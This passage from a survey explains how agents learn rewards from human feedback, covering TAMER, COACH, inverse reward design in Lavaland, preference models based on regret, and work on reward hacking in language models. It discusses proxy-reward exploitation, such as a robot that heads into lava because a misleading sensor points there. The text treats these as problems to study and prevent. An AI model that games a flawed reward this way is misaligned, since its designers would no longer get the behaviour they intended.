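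The first experiment also included a kind of teacher that neither hypothesis had predicted. In the 2019 analysis, 16 of the 39 people rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Most of them had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they had not misunderstood it. Their feedback showed which places were allowed but very little about where to go. Even a learner that interpreted the feedback as a message would have trouble finding the house from the rewards along the path.

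### Feedback that depends on what the learner already does

Both of these learners assume that an action is right or wrong regardless of what the learner did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

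Each participant trained one dog for three rounds. In the first two, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third, it always behaved like the alright dog, so all participants judged the same first step. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to that step was +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. People apparently praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

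Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, found a similar dependence in a task with no route to learn. They asked 243 people to guide a partner, which was actually a program, to one of 64 objects that varied in six features, such as colour and shape. On the fourth turn the partner always chose an object that shared two features with the target. On a scale from −2 to 2, teachers' feedback on this choice averaged −0.27 if it kept the feature that had been right on both previous turns, −0.93 if it kept only the feature from the latest turn, and −1.32 if both matching features were new. Teachers therefore gave the lowest scores to the partner that had in principle discovered the most. Sarin and Cushman think that teachers wanted to establish common ground before moving on, although teachers may also have disliked seeing a partner drop something it had got right.

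MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose that three actions in some state are worth 1, 2 and 3 if the learner behaves well afterwards. A learner that almost always takes the worst one has a V of about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of +1 and earns praise. Once the learner has switched to the best action, V is about 3 and the middle action has an advantage of −1. The best action itself now has an advantage of about 0, which would explain why teachers praise a good habit less and less. (A later section takes up a related account of how people compare clips, which measures behaviour against the best policy instead of the current one.)

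No fixed reward function can describe this pattern, because R̂(s, a) holds only one number for each action in each state. TAMER's regression blends old and new feedback, so the agent can forget a behaviour as praise for it fades. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying below that for moving.

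Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no reward model. It uses each piece of feedback to adjust the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The numbers θ determine the policy, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which θ must change to make action a more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves θ unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for rare actions having fewer chances to receive feedback. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, this procedure moves towards a policy that small changes cannot improve. Trainers can only estimate the advantage, because they have to guess the learner's policy from its behaviour.

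The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, including going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER failed at the two behaviours that the trainer built up from simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew which strategies COACH was meant to support, so the comparison is little evidence of how ordinary users would do.

COACH may well get closer to what trainers mean, but it still stores a policy. The trainer has to think about her goal to judge whether a step is an improvement, but her feedback only makes the robot take that step more or less often. COACH would fail at the shut door on the five-place map, just as the robot with stored moves would.

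### From approved actions to the goal behind them

A learner could learn more by asking why the teacher approved. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people do this, and that it makes learning from a person different from learning from the weather or a bee sting. Their argument depends on the difference between reward and value. Praise that is only a reward gives the learner no information about what comes next. But if praise reports the teacher's estimate of an action's value, something later must make the action valuable, and the learner can try to work out what.

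In one example, a toddler climbs onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object that his mother knows is a knife. She scolds him for climbing. If he treats the scolding as a negative reward, he learns that the chair is a bad place to be, but if he sees the chair, counter and shiny object as parts of one plan, he can infer that she wants him to stay away from all three.

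The second child may learn far more from the same scolding, but he could also be wrong, since his mother might have been worried about a wobbly chair. She scolded him for one action, and he needed some idea of what mothers care about to conclude anything about the knife.

The map with five places shows how much such an assumption adds. Suppose a trainer praises the step from S to A and the step from A to G. A learner that initially considers every policy equally likely now knows what to do at S and A but not at B or C, so it has no reason to take the detour through them when the door shuts. Another learner assumes that the trainer wants it to reach one particular place and praises steps along the shortest way there. That place cannot be S or A, because she praised leaving both, or B or C, because the shortest way to either begins with the step to B. The learner can therefore conclude that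 the goal is G and, if it knows the map, take the detour as soon as the door shuts.

If the learner allows that the trainer may also value places along the way, as a dog owner might value the path, the same praise is equally consistent with A and G both being good. A learner that believes this and discounts the future may go to A after the door shuts, because A is closer.

One of the programs in the 2019 dog experiments had a version of this problem. It considered only the 398 policies that would be best for some assignment of +1, 0 or −1 to the tiles, so it could use praise in one place to infer something about others. The program with equal starting probabilities considered 2,592 policies. The program that inferred rewards learned more slowly than this one in the first of the three experiments. Ho and colleagues explain that it was initially biased towards tasks in which the path tiles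 were themselves rewarding, and teachers had to show it that only the house was. They did not rearrange the garden afterwards, which would have shown whether inferring rewards helped it to find a new route.

A learner may also know exactly what its teacher wants without adopting that goal, and use the knowledge only to predict her praise. *Social is special* addresses this by proposing that people can adopt a teacher's rewards as their own. A student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences may come to enjoy writing them and continue after the mentor stops reading his work, which he would have no reason to do if he wanted only the praise.

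### What people infer from feedback

Ho and colleagues admit that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with rewards and punishments, so their evidence comes mostly from studies of imitation. In one, by Meltzoff in 1995, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to do something and fail. The children then imitated the action the adult had intended, although they had never seen it succeed. This shows that small children can infer a goal from actions. Praise gives them less information about the goal, because the teacher comments on the child's action instead of demonstrating one.

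Some more direct evidence suggests that people read intentions into feedback. Work by Meyer and others, reviewed in the 2019 paper, found that praise can lower people's opinion of their own ability if they believe the teacher already knows how able they are. A learner who treated praise only as a reward would not react like that. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) summarises four experiments in which people looked for the message in a punishment. They expected a punishment that imposed no loss on the offender to work as well as one that did, provided that it communicated something. Some of these results concern what people expect of punishment, which may differ from how they learn from it.

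*Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava, 2023) measured learning itself, using the Tower of Hanoi. Players of this puzzle move disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Five groups of 20 people, none of whom reported having played before, solved a four-disk version ten times, then tried a five-disk version five times without help. They could use at most about one and a half times the minimum number of moves.

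The groups differed only in the help they got with four disks. Some saw "good move +2" or "bad move −2" after each move, depending on whether it brought them closer to the target. Some saw a sub-goal, an arrangement with the three smaller disks together on one peg and the largest free to move.

| Help during training | Solved with four disks | Solved with five disks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 28% |
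| Score for each move | 91.5% | 41% |
| Score on request, for a small penalty | 62% | 35% |
| Sub-goal only | 52.5% | 22% |
| Sub-goal and score for each move | 94% | 54% |

People who had both the sub-goal and the scores did best on the new puzzle. The sub-goal alone did not help, perhaps because having two targets at once confused people. Gupta and colleagues report p-values of 0.0007 for the combination and 0.04 for the scores alone, each compared with no help. Their tests seem to treat each person's five attempts as independent, so the p-values are probably too low. The paper does not test the difference between 41% with the scores alone and 54% with both, so it does not establish whether the sub-goal added anything to the scores.

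Gupta and colleagues also modelled how people used the scores. A model in which people treat a score as information about an action's long-run value fitted better than one in which they treat it as an immediate reward. This agrees with *Social is special*. But another model, in which people follow the scores without learning from the puzzle itself, fitted nearly as well, and better under some settings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some people may have done this and could struggle once the scores stop.

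The scores came from a program that had already solved the puzzle. A move in the wrong direction lost as many points as a move in the right direction gained, so players could not gain points by repeating a loop of moves. The dog experiments showed that human teachers are seldom so consistent. The players could also see the target arrangement throughout, so the scores helped them learn how to reach a goal they already knew. This is easier than working out the goal from praise alone.

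## A robot that treats its reward function as a clue to what the designer wanted

In the dog experiments, the programs that inferred what their teacher wanted did better than the ones that simply maximised her praise. A robot can likewise treat a reward function written in advance as a clue to what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She writes a proxy reward and makes sure that it leads to good behaviour on lawns and dirt paths. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought of. Her reward function still returns a number for lava, and a robot that maximises this reward may drive straight in.

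In inverse reward design, the robot instead considers why Alice chose this reward function. Presumably she chose it because it worked on the terrain she had in mind, so her choice is evidence about grass and dirt, but not about lava.

### From one reward function to a range of them

In the model, each route has features, φ, which here are the numbers of grass, dirt, target and lava cells along it. A reward function is a list of weights, w, one for each feature. The reward for a route is w·φ, the sum of each count times its weight. Alice's true weights are w\*, but she cannot write them down exactly, so she writes a proxy, w̃, with a training world, M, in mind.

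The robot needs a model of how she chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average features of the routes the robot would take in the training world if it planned with w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best one available.

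Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's belief about what Alice wants once it has seen her proxy:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The left side is the probability that a candidate w is the true set of weights. P(w) is the robot's prior for that candidate. The exponential is large if the behaviour that Alice's proxy produces in training scores well under w. Z(w), the normalising constant, sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written, using the behaviour each would have produced.

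Without Z(w), the robot would favour candidates that give high rewards to every route. A candidate that adds 100 points to every route raises the score of the behaviour in training, but it raises the score of the behaviour from any other proxy by the same amount, so dividing by Z(w) cancels the bonus.

Z(w) is very hard to compute because there may be infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour each one would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One adds up the exponentials for a limited sample of proxies. They found that it helped to include the behaviour that w itself would produce in the sample, probably because a small sample may otherwise contain nothing that w rates highly, which would make Z(w) too small and w look too likely.

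The other approximation replaces the proxies with all the possible routes ξ in the training world:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β

This gives the same posterior as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in the training world with Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

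Her proxy affects the robot's conclusions only through the behaviour it produces in training. If she had written different weights that led to the same routes, the conclusions would be the same.

### A patch of lava

Suppose the robot considers only two candidate reward functions, which are identical except that one gives a lava cell 0 and the other gives it −10. No route in the training world crosses lava, so both candidates give every route there the same reward. The exponentials and normalising constants are therefore the same for both, and the posterior equals the prior. If the robot started with odds of 90 to 10 that lava is harmless, it still has those odds when it finds a lava cell in its way and must either cross it or take a detour that lowers its reward by 2.

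| | Lava worth 0 (90%) | Lava worth −10 (10%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | −10 | −1 | −10 |
| Go round | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Given the same uncertainty from inference, a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, while one that chooses the route with the best worst case goes round. The caution therefore comes from the planning rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over candidate reward functions is the same as planning with their mean, which here gives lava a reward of −1. An expected-value planner would go round only if it put the chance of harmful lava above 20%.

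Worst-case planning can also fail, because the robot works with a sample of candidates from the posterior, and the sample may not include the bad one. Twenty draws from the beliefs above would miss it about 12% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results when the robot looked for the worst candidate separately at each step of a route than when it used one candidate for the whole route. That single candidate had to capture the worst case for every type of cell at once.

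The result also depends on what the robot compares each route with. If we measure everything relative to crossing, crossing scores 0 under both candidates and going round scores −2 or +8. The worst case for going round is now −2, so the "cautious" robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average features of the behaviour in training, and the other routes available. They found that the training features worked best, which make a robot in doubt try to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have met in training. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the best reference point to vary from task to task.

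### Lavaland

The main experiments took place in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs in which a robot entered lava, comparing robots that planned directly with the proxy reward to robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning.

In the side-effect version, the robot could recognise lava, but the proxy's weight for it was arbitrary. In the reward-hacking version, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava produced the target's reading on one sensor and grass's reading on the other, so a literal robot whose proxy relied on the wrong sensor headed for the lava. A robot using inverse reward design accounted for the fact that a reward function based on the other sensor would have worked equally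 well in training, and it went to a target that both sensors identified. In both versions, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava substantially less often than the literal robot.

These versions assume that the robot has a ready-made indicator for lava, which is unlikely if its designer never thought of lava. In a harder version, the terrain was hidden, and the robot instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

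The researchers turned these values into a proxy in two ways. In the first, they fitted a linear reward to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains, and the results were much like those of the simpler versions. Many sets of weights fit the safe terrains equally well, and a worst-case planner takes into account those that imply a heavy penalty for lava. In the second, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. All the robots did worse with this proxy. The classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target, and the inference was harder because the reward was no longer a linear function of the numbers.

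### Lava, gold and the shut door

The robot avoids lava because it has no information about how Alice values it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold in the lava's place. It has recovered a set of goals, each of which would have made Alice's reward function a reasonable choice for the training world, so its success in Lavaland does not mean that it has recovered her actual goal.

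On the map with five places, suppose the designer's proxy gives 1 for stepping to A. Another reward function, which subtracts 1 for every move until the robot reaches G, explains her choice of proxy equally well, but it would send the robot around through B and C once the door shuts and blocks its route. A robot that takes the proxy literally walks to A with no doubt about the goal. One that treats the proxy as a clue at least recognises that she may have wanted it at G, though it can't determine from the proxy alone which she meant.

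The set of goals the robot considers may not contain the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also list their simple model of designers' errors as a limitation, since real designers may have systematic biases. This could be a serious problem: in the dog experiments, a program that assumed the teachers were good reward designers would usually conclude that they wanted the dog to walk in loops. In the Lavaland experiments, the researchers drew the proxies at random in the simple versions and chose the values themselves in the harder one, rather than asking people to design rewards.

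### Asking about second-best choices

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to handling misspecified rewards. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) illustrate why with a program that buys flights. Alice prefers cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adds a penalty for stops but forgets to add one for overnight flights. In training, the program correctly picks a $7 non-stop flight, so she never notices the omission, and the next time it buys an overnight flight. Inverse reward design can learn from her final reward function only that the $7 flight was the best one on offer.

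Their method offers Alice a small set of reward functions and asks her which is best. In this case, both ignore stops, but one would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She would not normally buy either, but her preference for the $8 flight shows that she minds flying overnight. If there are ten reward functions, a perfect designer asked to name the best can give at most ten different answers. Comparing the functions in pairs can reveal her complete ranking, out of more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

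To choose a question, the program estimates how much it will learn from the answer:

information = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | true reward) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even with her goal known, because she might find the options hard to tell apart. A good question is therefore one whose answer the program cannot predict but Alice can give easily.

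Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in 100 new environments. Even when questions were chosen at random, those with small sets of options led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five questions. Choosing informative questions improved the results further. A large set of options was better for the first question because it quickly identifies the best behaviour in training.

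One comparison shows the danger of leaving the true goal out of the candidates. The true reward depended on interactions between features. When the program considered only linear rewards, it became confident but did badly in the new environments. It did well when it considered rewards that included these interactions, even though Alice answered only questions about linear ones.

"Alice" was again simulated, and her answers followed the same formula, with the same β, that the program used to interpret them. Real designers' answers would not fit the formula so closely. The questions also don't help with the original lava problem. The program could ask about overnight flights because they were available in training, but Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training world. The robot would have to show Alice a world containing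 lava to learn about it.

### A reward function for each environment

Designers usually try to find one reward function that works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each environment and use inverse reward design to combine them. The posterior multiplies the evidence from the N environments:

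P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, Mᵢ)

A candidate reward function has to account for why each proxy was a good choice in its own environment. The proxies may disagree, because each needs to be right only about the trade-offs that matter in its environment.

In one study by Ratner and colleagues, 30 participants used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds. In another, 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Over the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found separate design much easier. To check whether the improvement came only from treating reward functions as evidence, the researchers treated the jointly designed reward as evidence too. This reduced its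 regret in the grid worlds, but separate design still did better.

The robot learned least about the goal when the training behaviour was easiest to produce. Ratner and colleagues measured how many reward functions produced the desired route in each environment, and how many did so in all five at once. Regret was highest when both numbers were large and lowest when both were small. When few reward functions work, a designer has to search harder for one, but the one she finds is more likely to be close to what she wants.

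Separate design had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. The trade-offs were trivial with only two types, and with all five, designing for one environment was about as hard as designing for all of them.

Unlike Alice, the participants in these studies did not have to decide what they wanted or notice that they had forgotten something. Ratner and colleagues showed them the desired route and asked for a reward function that would produce it, so that there was a known true reward to score against. The robots planned with the mean of the posterior, so they would cross the lava in the earlier example.

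### Later versions and language models

Several recent methods keep a range of possible rewards without following the 2017 model closely. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a process for non-experts, in which the designer first breaks a task down into measurable outcomes. The program keeps every set of weights for these outcomes that is consistent with the designer's stated preferences, and requests more preferences until the range of remaining weights is small enough.

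Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case without first inferring how likely each reward is. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy on the states and actions that some existing policy visits. The new policy then maximises its return under the worst reward that fits this description. With the rewards suitably rescaled, that amounts to maximising

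r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

E[proxy] is the average proxy reward of the new policy, and χ² measures how far its visits to states and actions differ from those of the existing policy. At r = 1 the second term vanishes and the agent maximises the proxy reward alone. As r falls, the penalty for departing from the existing policy grows. The correlation does not limit the reward for states that the existing policy never visits, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily bad, as it could for Alice's lava.

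Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and tomato watering, and on a language model trained with a reward learned from human feedback. In the last test, a network with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the existing policy, and were competitive with it on the true reward. Their method maximises the worst case, so the better worst-case returns are less impressive than they sound. They also recognise that the method may make an agent too cautious. Restricting the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features helps, but this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward used features that the agent had not seen in training.

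Other work on language models is based on a similar general attitude towards rewards. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a language model's objectives from its behaviour. They keep a distribution over possible objectives, because a single estimate would be overconfident when several fit. This reverses the roles in Alice's case, where the robot was drawing conclusions about a person. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ways to calibrate how a language model uses an imperfect reward to select its answers while running, so that it benefits from the reward without exploiting its errors.

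A theoretical result suggests why a single reward function may not be enough for a very capable robot, however cleverly the robot interprets it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximises an objective fixed in advance. They calculate a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome and with the number of alternatives the agent needs in case it can't reach that outcome. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

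The theorem assumes, unrealistically, that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes have the same value, and argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive. If they are right, averaging over the posterior from inverse reward design would not help, because the average is another fixed objective and contains no more information about Alice's preferences than her reward function and the robot's prior did. They propose either limiting how far the agent departs from a safe starting policy, which also limits what it can achieve, or letting it keep asking the designer questions and updating its objective as it works. They leave open when continual updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

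## Learning from comparisons: why the result may describe good moves rather than the goal

For a complicated task, picking the better of two short clips of behaviour is usually easier than writing a reward function. In the method that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people make many such choices, a program fits a reward function to them, and an agent trains on that function. Developers have used this method for simulated robots, video games and chat models. Fitting the function requires an assumption about how people choose, and that assumption affects whether the function represents what they want achieved or only which moves they consider good.

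### From choices to a reward function

Suppose a person gives each clip a score, f, in her head. The standard model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that she picks clip 1:

P(clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f₁ − f₂)))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

To fit a reward function, the program computes the probability of each choice people made, then adjusts the rewards to raise those probabilities. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P(choice made). A choice given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one given 98% adds only 0.02.

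Most researchers assumed that f is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead. Regret builds on the optimal advantage of an action:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The best action in a state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. Unlike the advantage in COACH, this one compares an action with the best possible behaviour, not with what the learner currently does. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and f is the negative of the regret. If chance plays no part in the transitions, the sum simplifies to

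regret = V\*(start) − [ partial return + V\*(end) ]

The regret model therefore takes into account where a clip starts and where it leaves the agent. The partial-return model ignores both.

Suppose a robot moves on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until it reaches the goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in a second clip it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will pick each one half the time. In the second clip, though, the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so the regret is 4, compared with 0 in the first. The regret model therefore predicts that people will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

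### Choices about a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, with a task in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. A delivery earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per move. Participants learned these amounts and drove the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

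The regret model described these choices better than the partial-return model did, but neither described them well. The regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the partial-return model 0.62, while guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. Some of each model's loss was unavoidable, because participants could answer that two clips were equally good, and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on such an answer.

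More convincing evidence comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with correlations of about 0.3. They were evidently considering more than the rewards in the clip, whether or not regret is the exact formula they used.

The researchers also trained vans on the learned rewards. With small sets of choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, while with large sets both models did. But when the researchers left out clips in which the task ended early, the partial-return model learned a reward function that made the van drive far worse than at random.

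Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips is preferred, but it can determine whether reaching the goal is worthwhile at all. Clips that end early help because the researchers fixed the reward after the end at 0, which gives the other rewards a reference point.

### An advantage function under the name of reward

The later paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The program looks for a function of states and actions whose sums over the clips explain people's choices. If people choose by summed advantages, this function is an estimate of the optimal advantage. The program then passes this estimate, as the reward, to an agent that adds up future rewards.

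In the training world this mistake does surprisingly little harm. Every state has an action with an advantage of 0, and no action has more. The most an agent can collect from any state is therefore 0, so V\* for this new reward is 0 everywhere, and the Bellman equation becomes

Q\*(s, a) = A\*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A\*(s, a)

The best actions are the same as before, whatever the discount factor. The agent doesn't need to plan, because it can take the action with the highest value in its current state, as TAMER does. The mistake can even be useful. In 100 grid worlds, a standard trial-and-error algorithm learned faster from the advantages than from the true rewards, because it got immediate feedback on every move. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the partial-return assumption has worked so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

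The argument requires the highest value in each state to be exactly 0, but a learned estimate will be slightly off. Small errors can make a loop add up to more than 0, which creates a positive circuit like those that trapped Kermitbot. If instead every loop adds up to less than 0, an agent that doesn't discount will always head for an ending, even in a task it should continue indefinitely.

The 2023 experiments confirmed this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated choices. In each of 1,080 runs, the researchers compared an agent that added up the learned values with one that took the highest-valued action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

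Subtracting the highest value in each state removes the problem, but it could distort the rewards if people had judged by partial return. Using clips that continue past the end of the task is safer. This moved the highest values closer to 0 but not to 0, so Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid ending the task often remains.

### The shut door again

Even perfectly learned advantages can fail when the world changes. A calculation on the five-place map illustrates this, though nobody has run it as an experiment. Suppose every step has a reward of −1. The best return from S is −2 through A and −3 through B, so stepping to B has an advantage of −1. Every other step is the best one available from its place, so its advantage is 0.

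| Step | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | −1 | 0 |
| A to G | −1 | 0 |
| S to B | −1 | −1 |
| B to C | −1 | 0 |
| C to G | −1 | 0 |

Now somebody shuts the door, so the robot stays at A if it tries to move from A to G. The robot's model of the world includes this change. It starts at S and plans perfectly, without discounting.

| Plan | Total true reward | Total advantage |
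|---|---|---|
| Go to A and push at the door for ever | −∞ | 0 |
| Take the detour | −3 | −1 |

The robot takes the detour when given the true reward, but pushes at the door forever when given the advantages as its reward. Pushing still has an advantage of 0 because it used to lead to G. The robot has an accurate map of the new world, but its rewards reflect the consequences of actions in the old one.

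The shaping theorem no longer applies to the advantages once the door is shut. The 2023 paper shows that Ng and colleagues' method produces these advantages when the potential Φ is V\*, and shaped rewards should give the same best route as the original reward whether the door is open or shut. But the shaping formula depends on where the robot lands. With the door shut, staying at A would earn −1 + V\*(A) − V\*(A), which is −1, and a robot with that reward would take the detour. The advantages depend only on the state and the action, so they still reflect the average result under the old transitions.

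### Which rewards survive a change in the world

One remedy is to assume that people judge by regret and look for a reward function whose advantages explain their choices. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that, given unlimited choices from people who do judge this way, the best-fitting reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

Choices based on partial return offer no such guarantee. One example is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. Someone who always picks the higher partial return prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

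However, the proof applies only to the world in which people made their choices. If we use the advantages as a reward function and compute the advantages again, we get the same numbers. The advantages therefore explain regret-based choices exactly as well as the true reward does, and more data cannot separate the two. Skalse and colleagues prove the general principle that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous. Here, people's choices are computed from advantages alone, so we cannot tell from them which of several reward functions with the same advantages is the true one.

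Letting the reward depend on the landing state does not settle whether the result describes the goal or only good moves, either. Skalse and colleagues showed that training does not constrain the reward for a new transition, such as the one from A back to A.

The missing information has to come from an assumption about the form of the reward. Suppose the program assumes that every step on the map has the same reward, c. If people who judge by regret prefer the step to A over the step to B, c must be negative, and with any negative c the robot takes the detour once the door shuts. If they judged by partial return, they would have no preference between the two steps, and the program could not determine whether c was negative or positive.

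The delivery experiment made such an assumption. Its reward functions were weighted sums of six features, so a penalty learned for brick roads applied to brick anywhere. Knox and colleagues tested the rewards learned from human choices on 100 other maps and found no significant difference between the regret and partial-return models. One plausible reason is that six weights could not represent a separate value for every move in every cell, so even the program with the wrong model of people had to learn something general. A neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers would not be forced to generalize in this way.

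In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) studied a different restriction, that the reward depends only on the state, and used demonstrations instead of comparisons. They showed that if the true reward has this form and the possible transitions tie the values of all the states together, a state-only reward learned in one world stays correct when the transitions change.

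The condition about transitions matters on the five-place map because the robot has a real choice only at S, which gives little information about the separate values of the other places. A state-only reward of −1 for each step from B and 0 for each step from anywhere else produces the same advantages as the true reward, and it still leads the robot to push at the door. A separate problem is that even a reward that depends on the right kind of thing may follow a cue that always accompanied the goal in training.

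### Learning a policy without a reward function

Fitting a reward function under the regret model takes a lot of computation, because the optimal values change every time the program adjusts the rewards. Knox and colleagues (2022) estimated these values from a set of policies prepared in advance. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by not learning a reward function.

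Their method uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for varying its actions. There the optimal advantage is simply the logarithm of the probability with which the best policy takes the action, multiplied by a constant:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

Putting this into the logistic model gives a loss that contains only the policy. Training raises the probability of actions in the clips people chose, relative to those in the clips they rejected.

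This is simpler, and it doesn't present good moves as a goal. But like COACH, it leaves the agent with only a policy, which doesn't help when the door is shut. A reward function fitted under the regret model takes more work to learn and requires an assumption about its form, but if that assumption is right, the agent can use the function to find the detour.

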